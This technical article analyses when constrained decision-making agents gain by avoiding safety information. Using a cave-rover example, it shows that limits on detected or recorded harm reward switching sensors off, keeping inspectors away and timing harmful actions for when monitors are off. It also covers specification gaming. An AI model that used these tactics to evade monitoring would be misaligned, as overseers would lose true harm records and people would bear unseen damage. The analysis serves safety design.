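# Incentives for Constrained Agents to Avoid Information About Safety Costs

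## Agents that must limit harm they cannot see directly

Designers often want an artificial agent to maximise its reward, a number that scores how well the task is going, while keeping some kind of harm below a limit, called a constraint. For example, a warehouse robot may have to move goods quickly while seldom hitting people, and a software agent may have to release updates quickly while seldom breaking the service it maintains. In most such settings, the agent cannot see directly whether an action will do harm. It has to rely on sensors, test results or records, and it often decides how many of these to consult. Under some ways of writing the constraint, an agent that maximises reward does better by not finding out whether its situation is harmful, but under others it has no reason to avoid finding out.

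Suppose a robot earns reward for each trip across a stretch of ground, under a rule that forbids it to enter ground it knows to be dangerous. Its hazard sensor sometimes gives a warning that forces it to take a longer route, so turning the sensor off lets it always take the short one. The ground is just as dangerous as before, so the robot makes more trips and drives into danger more often, but never breaks the rule. A rule about knowledge and an agent that is good at earning reward are enough to produce this behavior, without malfunction or deceit. A detective in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* identifies the same gap. He rewords the robots' rule against harming people so that it covers only harm a robot knows about, and points out that a robot could then put poison in someone's food if it did not know what the substance was.

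*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of ways in which machine-learning systems can go wrong, describes a similar problem. A cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes might close its eyes. Its designers want a clean office, but the robot sees the office imperfectly, so they end up rewarding what it perceives. In principle, some reward function over actions and observations always matches the true goal, but it is often too complicated to use. The robot's problem comes from its reward, but a constrained agent with a sound reward can have the same problem because of its limit on harm.

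### Hidden states and beliefs

The usual model for an agent that acts over time without seeing the true state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the model with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels sometimes slip and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, so it can be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner without being sure which floor it is on.

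In symbols, following Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a POMDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $O$. Three functions connect them:

- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $Z(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$.

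The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over the states, where $b(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to state $s$ given everything it has observed, and $b_0$ is the belief at the start. The agent needs the whole distribution rather than only the most likely state because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a lost robot may need to stop and read a sign, and its best guess alone does not show how lost it is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here based on beliefs.

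After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, write the rule out with its denominator:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. The factor $Z$ then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

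An agent's belief can also change when it observes nothing special. In one of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, there are four squares in a row, with the goal on the third. The agent starts out believing that it is equally likely to be on any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. It now assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 to each of the second and fourth. Similarly, the absence of a warning from a hazard sensor is some evidence of safety, but only if the sensor is on.

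A POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Stopping to ask for directions takes time, and a robot that drives forward may discover a dead end by crashing into it. The agent therefore decides whether to switch on its sensor in the same calculation it uses to choose a route.

### Reward, true cost and recorded cost

To turn a POMDP into a constrained POMDP, Ho and colleagues add a cost function $C(s,a)$, which gives the harm done by action $a$ in state $s$, and a limit $\hat{c}$. The agent cannot see $s$, but it can average over its belief. The expected cost of an action is then

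$$C(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a).$$

Write $V_R^\pi(b_0)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ from the starting belief, and $V_C^\pi(b_0)$ for its expected total cost. The agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(b_0) \le \hat{c}.$$

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition with a single cost. The best policy may depend on the agent's whole history, and exact planning is intractable in general, even with a known model and no constraint. The paper's algorithm keeps only a window of recent observations and actions, and it has the first finite-time bounds on both lost reward and constraint violation for an agent that learns by acting. The bounds apply to averages and assume that the distant past gradually stops affecting the agent's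 current belief. Arguments about what an ideal constrained agent has reason to do therefore concern a benchmark that working systems only approximate.

In this definition, $C$ depends on the real state and the action, not on any observation. It is the true cost, the harm that occurs whether or not anyone notices. The recorded cost is the figure a working system gets from a source such as a bump sensor, a human reviewer or a learned model of harm, and it can be lower than the true cost.

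*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example in which feedback on real costs fails to make an agent choose the safe action. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost budget is 0. The unsafe event is rare and happens to be missing from the data behind the cost model, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions and the agent picks the unsafe one. Feedback on the real cost reveals the violation, and the training procedure responds by putting more weight on cost. Because the predicted costs are equal, the extra weight gives the agent no reason to switch to the safe action.

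That gap is an accident of the data, but an agent's own behaviour can also create one. In the toy world of *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent without a constraint learned to cover dirt up and never deliver it, which earned a measured reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. An agent could game a count of harm in the same way.

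Constraints differ in what they count and when they apply. A designer can limit expected total true cost once, at the start, as in the formula above. The designer can instead count harm only when it is detected, forbid an action while the believed probability of harm is too high, or reapply the limit on expected total cost after every observation.

### The value of information

The practice of assigning a value to an observation goes back to Howard's 1966 paper on *information value theory*, which valued the reduction of any uncertainty that bears on a decision. For POMDPs, Laouar and colleagues define this value as the best value an agent can reach when it uses its observations ("closed-loop") minus the best it can reach when it plans without them ("open-loop"). *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) objects to this as a practical measure because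 most agents keep receiving observations even if they planned as though none would come. The objection has little force for an agent that switches its sensor off, since that agent then receives no observations.

With a constraint $K$ in place, the value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI}_K = V_K^{\text{with}} - V_K^{\text{without}},$$

where each term is the highest expected reward the agent can reach under $K$, first with the observation and then without it. With no constraint the difference cannot be negative, because an agent that has the observation can always act as if it had not. A constraint may take that option away. If it does, the difference can drop below zero and the agent loses reward by knowing.

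Both terms count only reward. Harm enters only through $K$, so even when the value is negative, the world may well be worse off without the observation.

### Information avoidance and its look-alikes

Information avoidance, for a constrained agent, means declining a free observation, or giving up reward to prevent one, because having it would lower the reward the agent can reach. This is close to a definition that economists use for people. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows that the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. In one experiment the paper reviews, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their test result for one type of herpes virus, and 16 per cent did so for the type that most of them thought more serious. People often avoid information because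 bad news is unpleasant in itself. The agents in a POMDP have no such feelings, so any avoidance has to come from the reward and the constraint.

Agents most often skip an observation because making it reduces their reward too much, which is different from avoiding the information. If a test would raise expected reward by 3 but deducts 5, a sensible agent skips it, even though the information has positive value. Removing the deduction and checking whether the agent still declines can separate the two reasons. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) builds this check into a test of language models. A model may inspect safety evidence before a deployment worth 100 points. Inspection is free in some conditions and deducts 60 points in others. Separately, a finding may bring no duty to fix the problem, a duty alone, or a duty together with possible delay or cancellation.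 If a model stops skipping inspection once it is free, the deduction explains the skipping. Avoidance is the better explanation if the model inspects willingly until a finding could lead to losing the deployment.

Inattention is harder to rule out, because from outside it can look the same as avoidance. In the standard experiments, people divide money without seeing the other person's payoff unless they choose to reveal it. Someone who is bored or overwhelmed may reveal nothing and take the larger sum, which in the classic version is also the selfish choice. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* warns that researchers may therefore overestimate deliberate ignorance. The economists Exley and Kessler, with data from 4,626 participants, found that 66 to 81 per cent of apparent avoidance remained when a wish to look good could not explain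 it. Other motives, such as a dislike of bad news, explained some of what remained, but they also found signs of laziness, inattention and confusion. Similarly, a count of the checks that an AI system skips is evidence of avoidance only if the skipping changes with what the agent stands to lose by knowing.

Avoiding evidence also differs from failing to draw conclusions from it. Golman and colleagues use "information avoidance" to cover both, including people who see the evidence but don't draw the obvious conclusion. In one of their examples, people put a price on a gamble with unknown odds. They raised the price after news that raised the lowest possible chance of winning, but didn't change it after news that cut the highest possible chance. For constrained agents, it helps to call this biased inference, which means drawing conclusions from evidence in a way that favours what the agent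 is already doing. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because it determines the agent's new belief once the agent has made an observation. An agent that always updates by the rule can therefore keep a warning from affecting its belief only by not receiving the warning.

### The two-tunnel example

A small example, adapted from the cave rover of Ho and colleagues, is enough to compare the constraints. A rover has to get through a cave by one of two tunnels. The reward is 10 for tunnel A and 4 for tunnel B, both figures chosen for illustration. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks does damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks and a cost of 0. Rocks don't change the reward for A, so a rover with no constraint would always take it.

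Before choosing, the rover can use a free sensor that reads "rocky" or "clear" for tunnel A and is right 80 per cent of the time. Using it does not move any rocks, so the sum in Bayes' rule reduces to the starting belief of 0.5. The probability of a "rocky" reading is

$$P(\text{“rocky”}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The first product covers a rocky tunnel that the sensor reads correctly, the second a clear tunnel that it gets wrong. After a "rocky" reading the rover's belief that A is rocky becomes

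$$P(\text{rocks} \mid \text{“rocky”}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.8.$$

A "clear" reading also has probability 0.5, and it comes from a rocky tunnel only when the sensor is wrong:

$$P(\text{rocks} \mid \text{“clear”}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.2.$$

Multiplying each belief by the damage of 10 gives the expected cost of tunnel A.

| Sensor reading | Probability of the reading | Belief that A is rocky | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B |
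|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sensor off) | – | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Rocky" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| "Clear" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

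## Why a limit on expected cost gives no reason to avoid information

An expected-cost constraint is a limit on expected total true cost that the designer sets once, at the start. Under such a constraint $K$, a free observation never lowers the reward the agent can reach, so $\mathrm{VOI}_K \ge 0$. An agent that maximises reward within the limit therefore has no reason to switch off a free sensor, though the sensor may be useless to it because $\mathrm{VOI}_K$ can be zero.

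The short proof uses the fact that the agent can ignore what it sees. A longer proof replaces the limit with a penalty for harm, then applies an older result about decisions without constraints.

### Ignoring the observation

Take any policy $\pi$ that satisfies the limit without the observation. Now give the agent the observation $y$, and let it follow a policy $\pi'$ that takes no notice of $y$:

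$$\pi'(a \mid h, y) = \pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the rest of the agent's history, and each side is the probability of taking action $a$. The two policies lead to the same states and actions with the same probabilities. Reward and true cost depend only on states and actions, so

$$V_R^{\pi'}(b_0) = V_R^{\pi}(b_0) \quad\text{and}\quad V_C^{\pi'}(b_0) = V_C^{\pi}(b_0) \le \hat{c}.$$

The policy $\pi'$ therefore satisfies the limit too, and it earns the same reward. The same argument applies to every policy the agent could have used without the observation, including the best one, so the agent can do at least as well with the observation as without it.

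The agent can still ignore the observation, even though it chooses its actions from its belief and the observation changes that belief. To do so, it also keeps track of the belief it would have had without the observation, and acts on that one.

The same reasoning shows that a more accurate sensor is never worse than a less accurate one. If a rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, the rover can reverse one reading in six at random to get readings that are right 70 per cent of the time. It can therefore do anything it could have done with a 70 per cent sensor. The statistician David Blackwell (1951) generalised this in *Comparison of Experiments*. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, it lets a decision maker attain every combination of expected losses, one for each possible state of the world, that the other allows. Blackwell proved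 that this holds whenever the decision maker can reproduce the other experiment's results by adding noise to those of the first. Switching a sensor off is equivalent to adding so much noise that its readings carry no information.

He also proved the converse for two possible states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a proof that covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* describes the approach of comparing whole sets of attainable results as somewhat agnostic. This approach suits problems with constraints because an agent that can reproduce another agent's actions in every state matches both its reward and its harm, wherever the designer sets the limit.

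### The two tunnels with a limit of 3

To see how much an observation can be worth, suppose the designer limits the cave rover's expected damage to 3, with rewards of 10 for tunnel A and 4 for tunnel B as before.

With the sensor off, the rover cannot always take A, because that would cost 5. If it always takes B, it leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy is to choose at random and enter A with the probability $p$ that uses up the allowance exactly, so $5p = 3$ and $p = 0.6$. The expected reward is

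$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6.$$

With the sensor on, the rover can use its allowance where the damage per trip is lowest. It enters A after every "clear" reading. That happens half the time and uses $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ of the allowance. The other 2 units go on entering A after some "rocky" readings. If it does so with probability $q$, then $0.5 \times 8 \times q = 2$ and $q = 0.5$. The expected reward is now

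$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4) = 8.5.$$

The sensor is worth 0.9. A sensor that was right only 70 per cent of the time would allow a reward of about 8.29, and a perfect one would allow 8.8. The more accurate sensor allows the higher reward, as Blackwell's theorem requires.

Expected damage is 3 with or without the sensor. With the sensor, the rover enters A 75 per cent of the time instead of 60, and 40 per cent of those trips cross rocks instead of 50. All of the benefit goes into reward, because the agent has no reason to keep damage below the limit. A designer who wants less damage has to lower the limit. With the sensor on, the rover could meet a limit of 1.8 and still earn a reward of 7.6.

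The value of the sensor depends on how tight the limit is:

| Limit on expected damage | Best reward, sensor off | Best reward, sensor on | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a limit of 0, the sensor is no use because even a "clear" reading leaves some chance of rocks, so the rover can never enter A. With a limit of 5 or more, the rover can always enter A and doesn't need the sensor. The sensor has positive value for limits in between, and its value is never negative at any limit.

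### Putting a price on harm

The longer proof starts by replacing the limit with a price. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the price of one unit of expected harm, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. The agent pays $\lambda$ for every unit above the limit and receives $\lambda$ for every unit below it, so a policy is worth

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_R^\pi(b_0) - \lambda\left(V_C^\pi(b_0) - \hat{c}\right).$$

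Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches at price $\lambda$. With the price fixed, the problem is an unconstrained POMDP in which action $a$ in state $s$ has reward $R(s,a) - \lambda C(s,a)$. $L$ also includes the constant $\lambda\hat{c}$, which does not affect the choice of policy.

For ordinary problems like this, it is well known that free information cannot hurt. The usual source is *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) by the statistician I. J. Good. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises it, Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, writes the proof out. Let $u(k,j)$ be the probability of reading $k$ multiplied by the expected payoff of action $j$ after that reading. An agent that has to choose before the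 reading gets the left side of this inequality, and an agent that chooses afterwards gets the right side:

$$\max_j \sum_k u(k,j) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_j u(k,j).$$

The agent must use one action for every reading on the left side, but it can choose the best action for each reading on the right. Since it could still choose the same action every time, the right side is at least as large as the left. It is strictly larger if there is some chance that the reading would change what the agent should do.

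At a price of 1.2, for example, tunnel B is worth 4. With the sensor off, tunnel A is also worth $10 - 1.2 \times 5 = 4$. With the sensor on, A is worth 7.6 after "clear" and 0.4 after "rocky", so the rover takes A after "clear" and B after "rocky". On average it gets $0.5 \times 7.6 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5.8$, compared with 4 when the sensor is off.

The statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem before Good did, in 1954, and Skyrms found an even earlier version by Frank Ramsey in two manuscript pages from the 1920s. Torsell also names Janina Hosiasson, who published a similar argument in 1931. In his 1966 paper, Howard used the difference between the two sides as the value of information.

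The proof also has a geometric form, which De Lara (2026) states briefly in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*. For any one action, expected payoff is a straight-line function of the belief. The best attainable payoff is the highest of these lines at each belief, so its graph is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. An observation replaces one belief with several that average out to it, as the rover's 0.8 and 0.2 average out to 0.5. Because the graph is convex, the average of the best attainable payoffs at those beliefs is at least the best attainable payoff at their average. Skyrms shows that the argument works even for learning that does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, provided that the agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have afterwards.

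To get back to the constrained problem, notice that a policy within the limit never pays anything at any price, and may receive something. Its value $L$ is therefore at least its reward, and $g(\lambda)$ is at least the best reward $V^*$ that the agent can reach under the limit. Every price gives an upper bound on $V^*$, and the lowest of these bounds is the most informative. Under conditions that usually hold, the lowest bound is exact, a property called strong duality:

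$$V^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} g(\lambda).$$

By Good's result, at every price $g$ is at least as high with the observation as without it. Its minimum is therefore at least as high too, which completes the proof.

For the rover with a limit of 3, the bounds at several prices are as follows:

| Price of harm $\lambda$ | $g(\lambda)$, sensor off | $g(\lambda)$, sensor on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
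| 0.75 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.2 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |

The lowest figures are 7.6 and 8.5, the same as in the direct calculation. Each occurs where the penalty per unit of damage equals the extra reward the rover could earn if the designer allowed one more unit of damage. With the sensor off, moving from B to A adds 6 to reward and 5 to expected damage, or 1.2 units of reward per unit of damage. With the sensor on, the rover already enters A after every "clear" reading. Any further trips must follow "rocky" readings, where the same 6 units of reward come with 8 units of damage, or 0.75 units of reward per unit of damage.

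At a price of 0.75, both columns show 8.5. If the designer dropped the limit and charged the rover a fixed penalty of 0.75 per unit of damage, the sensor would be worth nothing, because the rover could do no better than take A whatever the reading. Under the limit, the sensor is worth 0.9. The same information can therefore be worth quite different amounts to an agent under a fixed penalty and under a limit, but neither ever gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

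### When the price argument holds

Strong duality is not obvious here, because these constrained problems are not convex in the policy, and for non-convex problems the lowest bound is often higher than the best attainable reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* for agents that see the true state, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The main step is to show that, under the best policy for each limit, each extra unit of allowance adds no more reward than the one before. This holds because, given one policy that suits a tight limit and another that suits a loose one, some randomised policy achieves any weighted average of the two in both reward and cost. The rover's figures follow this pattern, since with the sensor on, the first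 unit of allowance adds 3 to the reward and each of the next four adds 0.75.

Problems where the state is hidden from the agent need a separate proof. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, give one for teams of agents, including teams of one. Their result applies to discounted problems with finitely many actions, countably many observations, bounded constrained costs and a reward that is bounded above. If Slater's condition also holds, some price attains the minimum, and that price can be above zero only if the best policy uses its whole allowance. The rover meets all of these conditions, since it can always take B and do no damage.

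The price argument also requires that the agent be able to choose at random. Suppose the rover must follow a fixed rule instead. With the sensor off and a limit of 3, it can only take B, which earns 4, but the lowest bound from prices is still 7.6, so the argument fails. With the sensor on, its best fixed rule is to take A after "clear" and B after "rocky", which earns 7. The sensor still helps here, and it cannot lower the best reward, because a rover that follows a fixed rule can also ignore the reading.

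When the agent must respect the limit under a range of possible models of the world, a gap can also open between the best attainable reward and the lowest upper bound that Lagrange multipliers give. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of this gap in which an uncertain probability lies within an interval. The gap disappears when the interval shrinks to a point, which leaves a single known model. The short proof does not use Lagrange multipliers, so a gap of this kind does not by itself give an agent a reason to avoid information.

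### What the result assumes

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and goes on to examine what the proof presupposes. With a limit on expected cost added, the presuppositions are these:

- Cost depends only on the state and the action. An agent cannot reduce it by failing to detect harm.
- The designer sets the limit once, and the limit averages over what the agent might observe. The rover may therefore read "rocky" and drive into A anyway.
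- The agent may ignore what it sees.
- The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using a sound model of the world and of its own sensors.
- Observing changes nothing except what the agent knows.
- Nobody else reacts to the observation.

Even in the tunnels, a rover that isn't free to ignore its readings can gain by avoiding them. Suppose a rule obliges the rover to take A after every "clear" reading and B after every "rocky" one. It then earns 7 and does expected damage of 1. With the sensor off, the rule doesn't apply, and the rover earns 7.6 and does damage of 3. The sensor therefore has a value of $-0.6$ to the rover.

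*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) isolates the same premise in a different setting. The decision maker there has several plausible probability distributions and judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff across them. In the example, a visible signal and a hidden state are each either 0 or 1. Under one distribution they always match, and under the other they never do. One action always yields 0. The other yields 1 if signal and state match and $-1$ if they don't. Without the signal, the decision maker takes the first action and is sure of 0. If it sees the signal and must take a different action for each value, it takes the risky action half the time, and its worst expected payoff is $-1/2$. The free signal has made it worse off. If it may also choose the same action for both values, the loss disappears. Iskandar proves that, in general, the value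 of a signal cannot be negative under this way of judging policies, as long as the decision maker can still choose any single action regardless of the signal.

An agent that expects to misuse evidence has a reason to avoid it. Skyrms points out that Good's proof requires the decision maker to be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. In one of his examples, a prisoner is convinced that a captor is about to implant a worm that will make the prisoner update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. An agent can also misuse evidence without expecting to, if its model of a sensor is wrong. If the rover's sensor is wired backwards, so that it is right 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, the policy that earned 8.5 still earns 8.5, but "clear" readings now come mostly from rocky tunnels. Expected damage rises from 3 to 4.5, which exceeds the limit that the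 rover would have met with the sensor off.

Skyrms illustrates an observation that changes the world with an old film comedy in which a man has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry. The world can also change while someone gathers information. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study a searcher who checks one location a day for a moving target and must name its location on the last day. If the chance of finding the target in each location is the same every day, extra days of checking never reduce the searcher's chance of being right, but otherwise they can. In one example with two locations, the searcher's best chance starts at two in three and falls with every day added, because each extra day gives the target another chance to move. The harm comes from the added time, since an extra look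 on the same day would not have lowered the searcher's chance.

Good's result also depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, an act is worth as much as the news it brings about the world. Suppose a chooser who follows this theory is offered a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor is just as reliable about people who get this offer. The chooser knows that taking both boxes will seem best whatever the look reveals, and that taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. So the chooser refuses to look, even though no constraint is involved. A planner for an ordinary POMDP has no such reason to avoid information, because the model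 treats an action as a cause of later states, not as evidence about the present state.

Other people may respond to an observation as well. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to markets and similar settings, where competitors may change their behavior because a rival has run an experiment. The state of the world then depends on whether the agent looks. The rover would face this problem if a supervisor closed tunnel A whenever the sensor was on. Under the same limit of 3 on true damage, it would earn 4 with the sensor and 7.6 without it.

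## Costs charged only when harm is detected

In practice, a limit on harm usually applies to recorded cost. A detection-triggered cost counts towards the limit only if a sensor or a person registers the harm. For example, a bump sensor records a collision only if it is on. An agent can therefore stay within its limit either by doing less harm or by making detection less likely, and the latter may reduce its reward less.

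### Why ignoring the observation no longer works

In the usual constrained POMDP, cost depends only on the state and the action. This is true even in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), where the agent sees only images.

A detection-triggered cost also depends on the observation $o$:

$$\tilde{C}(s,a,o) = D(s,a,o)\,C(s,a).$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the observation registers the harm and 0 otherwise. When the sensor is off, nothing registers harm, so $D$ is 0 whatever the agent does.

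The short proof for a limit on true cost relied on a policy $\pi'$ that ignores the observation and so matches the reward and true cost of the original policy $\pi$. Recorded cost may rise, however:

$$V_{\tilde{C}}^{\pi'}(b_0) \ge V_{\tilde{C}}^{\pi}(b_0).$$

As a result, $\pi'$ can break a limit that $\pi$ satisfies. The agent can ignore a reading when it chooses an action, but the reading still goes into the record.

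### The two tunnels with a limit on recorded damage

Suppose the designer limits the cave rover's expected recorded damage to 3. The record shows damage of 10 only if the rover enters tunnel A, the tunnel has rocks, and the sensor reported them.

With the sensor off, the rover always takes A. Its recorded damage is 0 and its reward is 10, but its true damage is 5, above the 3 that the designer had in mind.

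With the sensor on, the rover can enter A after every "clear" reading without adding to the record, although one in five of those trips crosses rocks. After a "rocky" reading, entering A has an expected recorded damage of 8. If the rover does so with probability $q$, then $0.5 \times 8 \times q = 3$ and $q = 0.75$. The expected reward is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 4) = 9.25,$$

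and the true damage is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.75 \times 8 = 4$. The value of the sensor is therefore $9.25 - 10 = -0.75$. The rover would give up as much as 0.75 of reward to keep the sensor off, and true damage would rise from 4 to 5.

Switching the sensor on both starts the recording and gives the rover information. If the sensor sent its readings only to the designer, each entry into A would have an expected recorded damage of 4, so the rover could enter A 75 per cent of the time and earn 8.5. Recording alone therefore lowers its reward by 1.5. If the rover can see the readings as well, its reward rises to 9.25, so the information adds 0.75. The rover avoids the sensor because it records damage, even though the information is useful. The rover also uses some of the information to do harm that the sensor will not record, which is why true damage rises from 3.75 to 4 when it can see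 the readings.

The incentive depends on the limit:

| Limit on recorded damage | Best reward, sensor off | Best reward, sensor on | Value of the sensor | True damage, sensor off | True damage, sensor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.75 | −2.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.25 | −0.75 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A rover that always takes A with the sensor on has a recorded damage of 4. If the limit is 4 or more, the rover can take A every time even with the sensor on, so it has no reason to switch the sensor off. The incentive disappears only because the limit no longer restrains the rover. A designer who tightens the limit in response to high damage makes the incentive stronger.

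Better sensors also strengthen the incentive. With a limit of 3, the rover earns 8.8 with a perfect sensor, 9.25 with one that is 80 per cent accurate, about 9.57 at 70 per cent and 10 at 60 per cent. It earns more with a less accurate sensor because that sensor misses more of the harm. Under a limit on true damage, the order is reversed.

Replacing the limit with a fixed price on recorded damage does not help either. At a price of 1.2 per unit, the rover gets 10 with the sensor off. With the sensor on, it gets 10 from A after "clear" and 4 from B after "rocky", an average of 7. In this example the rover does better without the sensor at any price above zero, whereas under a limit the incentive to turn the sensor off disappears once the limit is loose enough.

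### Sensors, monitors and missing labels

In the tunnel example, the same device informs the rover and records its damage, but many systems separate these jobs. Suppose an inspector examines the rover after each trip and detects rock damage 80 per cent of the time, whatever the rover's own sensor showed. The expected recorded cost of an action is then $0.8\,C(s,a)$, which depends only on the state and the action, so the proof for true cost still applies. With a limit of 3 on recorded damage, the rover earns 8.5 without its own sensor and about 9.06 with it.

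Such a rover has no reason to avoid its own sensor, but it has a reason to keep the inspector away, because it would then earn 10. An agent with a separate monitor may therefore want to learn about hazards while avoiding supervision. If it can tell when the monitor is off, it can also save its most harmful actions for those times. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a household robot that spills water only where the owner will not notice. If the water dries before the owner comes home, the robot never gets negative feedback for the spill.

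A gap in training data can produce similar behaviour even if nobody intended to count only detected harm. Harm labels often cover only part of the data, and a crude system might leave the missing costs at zero. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a method that estimates them instead. A human observer or an automatic system gives feedback on selected stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the method learns from this feedback which states are safe or unsafe, so it can estimate costs for behaviour that nobody reviewed.

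Filling in missing rewards with zeros can be sensible. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that giving unlabelled data a reward of zero often works well, without a learned model of the reward. The false labels introduce a bias, which they reduced by reweighting the data. When rewards cannot be negative, zero is the least favourable label, so an agent that learns from the data has little reason to seek out the unlabelled parts, but for a cost, zero is the most favourable label.

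In a training log of this kind, the average damage for entering tunnel A would be 0 with the sensor off and 4 with it on. An agent that learned from the log would switch the sensor off because it would wrongly conclude that this made the tunnel safe. A rover that exploits the recording rule may know the true damage. Correcting the labels would change the first agent's behaviour, but the rover would keep its sensor off until the designer changed the rule.

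### From the cleaning robot to monitored decision processes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an early example of the same incentive, a cleaning robot that closes its eyes. The paper points out that capping the reward would not help. A cap can rule out strategies that rely on an enormous, unlikely reward, but the robot gets only the ordinary reward for a clean office when it closes its eyes. The paper also recommends more realistic versions of an earlier "delusion box" experiment, in which agents distort their own perceptions to make their reward look high.

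Elsewhere, the same paper describes a setting in which an agent sees its reward only a small fraction of the time, while its score still depends on the reward at all times. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues develop a more general framework that keeps this separation, the monitored Markov decision process. The agent sees the state of its environment but not always its reward. A separate process, the monitor, determines at each step whether the agent sees the reward $r^{e}$ or only a mark, $\bot$, that means "missing". The monitor can have rewards or fees of its own, $r^{m}$. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

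$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^{e}_t + r^{m}_t\right),$$

where $r^{e}_t$ is the true reward even when the agent cannot see it. Harm enters as a negative reward, not through a limit, but a constraint could count unseen costs in the same way. Hiding a penalty then gains the agent nothing, because the penalty depends only on what the agent does in the environment.

The agent still has to learn from incomplete feedback. In one example from the paper, it moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B brings rewards of $-10$ and $+2$, and one between B and C brings $-1$ and $+1$. Monitoring is free. If the agent treats a missing reward as zero, it can make the trip between A and B appear to be worth $2$ instead of $-8$ by asking for monitoring only on the $+2$ leg.

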